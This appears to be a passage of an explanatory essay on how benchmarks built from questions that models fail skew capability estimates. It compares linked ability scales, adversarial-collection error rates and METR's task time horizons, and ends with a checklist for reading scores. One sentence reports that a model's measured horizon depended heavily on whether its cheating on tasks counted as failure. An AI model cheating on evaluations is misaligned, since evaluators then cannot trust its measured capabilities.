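The two invented tests show how linking helps. With a slope of 1, the equation converts a score s into the model's ability minus the test's difficulty, ln(s / (1 − s)). B's 54% on the first test puts it 0.15 units above that test's difficulty, and its 5% on the second puts it 2.9 units below that test's difficulty, so the second test is about 3.1 units harder. A's 7% on the first test puts it 2.6 units below that test's difficulty. B is therefore about 2.8 units more capable than A, although its launch score was lower (5% against 7%).

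However, the filter exaggerates this gap. On the whole pool, where A scores 78% and B 91%, the same formula puts them only 1.0 unit apart. Giving the first test a slope of 2.7 instead of 1 would correct this. A fitting program can find that slope if enough models have taken both the filtered test and some unfiltered ones, but not if filtered tests are the only ones the models have in common.

The estimate of the second test's difficulty is also doubtful, because B is the only link between the tests and the second test was built from questions B failed. A model as capable as B but with different weaknesses would score higher on the second test, making it look easier.

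Epoch AI rescales benchmark scores to correct for lucky guesses and known error rates. For example, it adjusts scores on the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, because 43% of the questions in the first three tiers had errors. It doesn't describe any correction for selection against particular models.

The filter probably does little harm to the adversaries' own index values. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, a score of 2.7%, like GPT-4o's on Humanity's Last Exam, gives about a tenth as much information about a model's capability as a score of 50% on a similar benchmark. The model's other scores will usually outweigh it.

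Estimates of new benchmarks' difficulty are affected more. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index. Few models had done well on those tests, and when almost every score is near zero, it is hard to tell a difficult test from an extremely difficult one. Any new test with low scores has this problem, but a strict filter guarantees that the adversaries will score low.

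Choosing benchmarks also introduces selection. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Preferring unsaturated benchmarks mildly filters whole tests for model failure. This lowers the index much less than it would lower a plain average, because the fit accounts for difficulty, but it still influences which skills count. Epoch AI reduces the problem by also including older benchmarks.

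A single number can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Filtering against one company's models could create a similar distortion.

Fitting individual items would allow better corrections, but Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for each item. Anyone who has those results should leave out the answers each adversary gave in the run that filtered the items.

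Despite these problems, linking benchmarks makes long-term progress much easier to see. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, even though the fit didn't use release dates. The pace seemed to have nearly doubled around April 2024, but this is less certain because the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

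### Measure how hard failures are to find

The number of attempts people need to fool a model helps measure its ability. Dynabench, a platform for collecting questions written to fool models, reports an error rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model was wrong and other people confirmed that the question was sound. If writers fool one model in 30 of 100 attempts and another in 10 of 100, each model would initially score near zero on a test made only of the questions that fooled it, but the error rates would show that the second model was fooled a third as often.

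Bowman and Dahl, who reject filtering as a way to build benchmarks, do see a use for this kind of measurement. They suggest "adversarial competitions", which would compare how hard it is to collect valid failures for each of several systems. Researchers would hold them periodically and rely on ordinary benchmarks in between. The proposal is only a few sentences long, but a fair competition would probably need rules like these:

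1. Assign writers to models at random, without telling them which model they face.
2. Give every writer the same topics, time and pay.
3. Have other people check each apparent failure, also without knowing the model.
4. Publish the number of attempts as well as the confirmed failures.

In the invented pool, someone drawing questions at random would need about 7 to find one that A fails five times in a row, and about 26 to find one that B fails five times in a row. Finding such a question now takes 3.5 times as many draws.

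The error rate depends on the writers as well as the model. Writers learn tricks, and a model with one well-known flaw may be easy to fool even if the flaw rarely matters in ordinary use. This makes it risky to compare rates from different years, but organisers could include the same old model in every round. If writers had become better at fooling models in general, that model's error rate would rise too.

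Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, tried a version in which models write the questions. A model has to answer its own question first, and if another model finds an error that the judges uphold, the question is out. Otherwise the other model tries to answer, and the question's author can challenge the result. Other models act as judges, and people decide when the judges disagree. The chance of success depends on an equation much like the one above:

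P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(answerer's strength − question's difficulty)))

A question's difficulty has two parts: how hard questions from the model that wrote it usually are, and how much this question differs from them. Each model therefore gets one rating for answering questions and another for writing them. Marro and colleagues ran the method with eight models on mathematics. The ratings were stable when they resampled the data, and correlated well with scores on human-designed tests.

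Unlike a model-failure filter, this method keeps valid questions that the other models solve, so a model gets credit for them. But it drops a question if the model that wrote it can't answer it correctly, so it can't measure performance on problems that are too hard for all the models writing questions. Marro and colleagues also warn against treating the question-setting rating as a measure of general ability, since it depends on the instructions the models receive.

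### Sample tasks without regard to model failure

Builders can avoid the problem by choosing tasks on some basis other than whether models fail them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, chooses them by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues write that existing benchmarks "are often adversarially selected for tasks that current models struggle with", which biases comparisons with people. They give HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples.

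Their own suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Skilled professionals spent 2,529 hours attempting them. METR then had each model try every task about eight times and fitted the equation

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time people needed for the task and β is the slope. The number h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. In this equation the difficulty of a task comes from human times, so it doesn't rise because models fail the task.

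METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A builder who kept only the tasks it always failed could publish a test of "two-hour tasks" on which GPT-5 scores zero, even though it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length.

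People's failures do affect the measurement, however, because the time for a task is averaged over successful attempts only. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. A two-hour task therefore took the people who succeeded about two hours, and many others may have failed it.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months on average. At 80% reliability, the horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate. Because all these models are on one scale, progress stays visible when researchers add harder tasks.

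By 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 tasks out of 228 that take people that long. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Metavert reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

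Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to AI research, so the weaknesses they revealed are better evidence than failures that someone had searched for.

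OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Its builders chose occupations in industries that contribute heavily to the US economy, then asked experienced professionals for tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score therefore measures the model against human experts, and 50% means that the graders have no overall preference.

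### Objections to unfiltered tests

One objection to unfiltered tests is that they saturate sooner, because they contain many items that good models already solve. METR (2026) wrote in a February progress report that even its expanded suite was nearly saturated, so it needed longer tasks. Those are expensive because they require paying professionals to spend days on each one.

This is a drawback, but filtered tests don't necessarily last longer, as SWAG showed. METR's tasks, by contrast, could measure models with horizons from 2 seconds to about 16 hours, a nearly 30,000-fold range. Builders can also reduce the drawback by testing only a random fraction of the easy items and weighting them, as described above.

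High reliability remains hard to measure with any kind of test. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, METR's method would put every model's 99% horizon at zero, however reliable the models were.

The other objection is that the task pool is itself selected. METR acknowledges in the same note that it has no precise definition of the population its tasks come from. All of them are self-contained, for example, although most work that takes people months involves other people. METR (2026) estimates that the mix of tasks can often change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI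 time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

METR's original tasks also had to be scorable by computer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Such selection probably makes models look better than they are, the opposite of a model-failure filter's effect. Naam uses Capabilities Index scores to estimate that the leading models in September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. OpenAI's data on its own internal work implied a horizon 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes.

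That ratio is hard to interpret because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation beyond the range METR considers reliable, and OpenAI's figure comes from different tasks. But other evidence points the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although they were improving about as fast on both. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of employees, including the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

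An unfiltered test can still misrepresent everyday work, but its builders' choice of tasks doesn't force any model's score towards zero, and readers can judge that choice by looking at the tasks. Readers have much less evidence for judging a filtered test if its builders don't publish the rejected items.

### A checklist for reading a headline score

- **Selection:** Find out whether items stayed in because models failed them, how many models had to fail, and on how many tries.
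- **Adversaries:** Set aside the scores of models that took part in the filter, and be cautious about their close relatives.
- **Rejected items:** Look for the yield and for scores on a sample of what the builders threw out. Without them, don't treat the score as accuracy on the whole kind of task.
- **Answer key:** Compare the score with the highest one a perfect model could get, which may be well below 100%.
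- **Human figure:** Check whether it describes an average person or only means that someone solved each task, and whether people and models faced the same scoring rule.
- **Conditions:** Note the date, the harness, the tools and the number of attempts.
- **Trend:** Compare newer models on the same items under the same conditions, or on a linked scale. Don't compare the launch scores of different tests.
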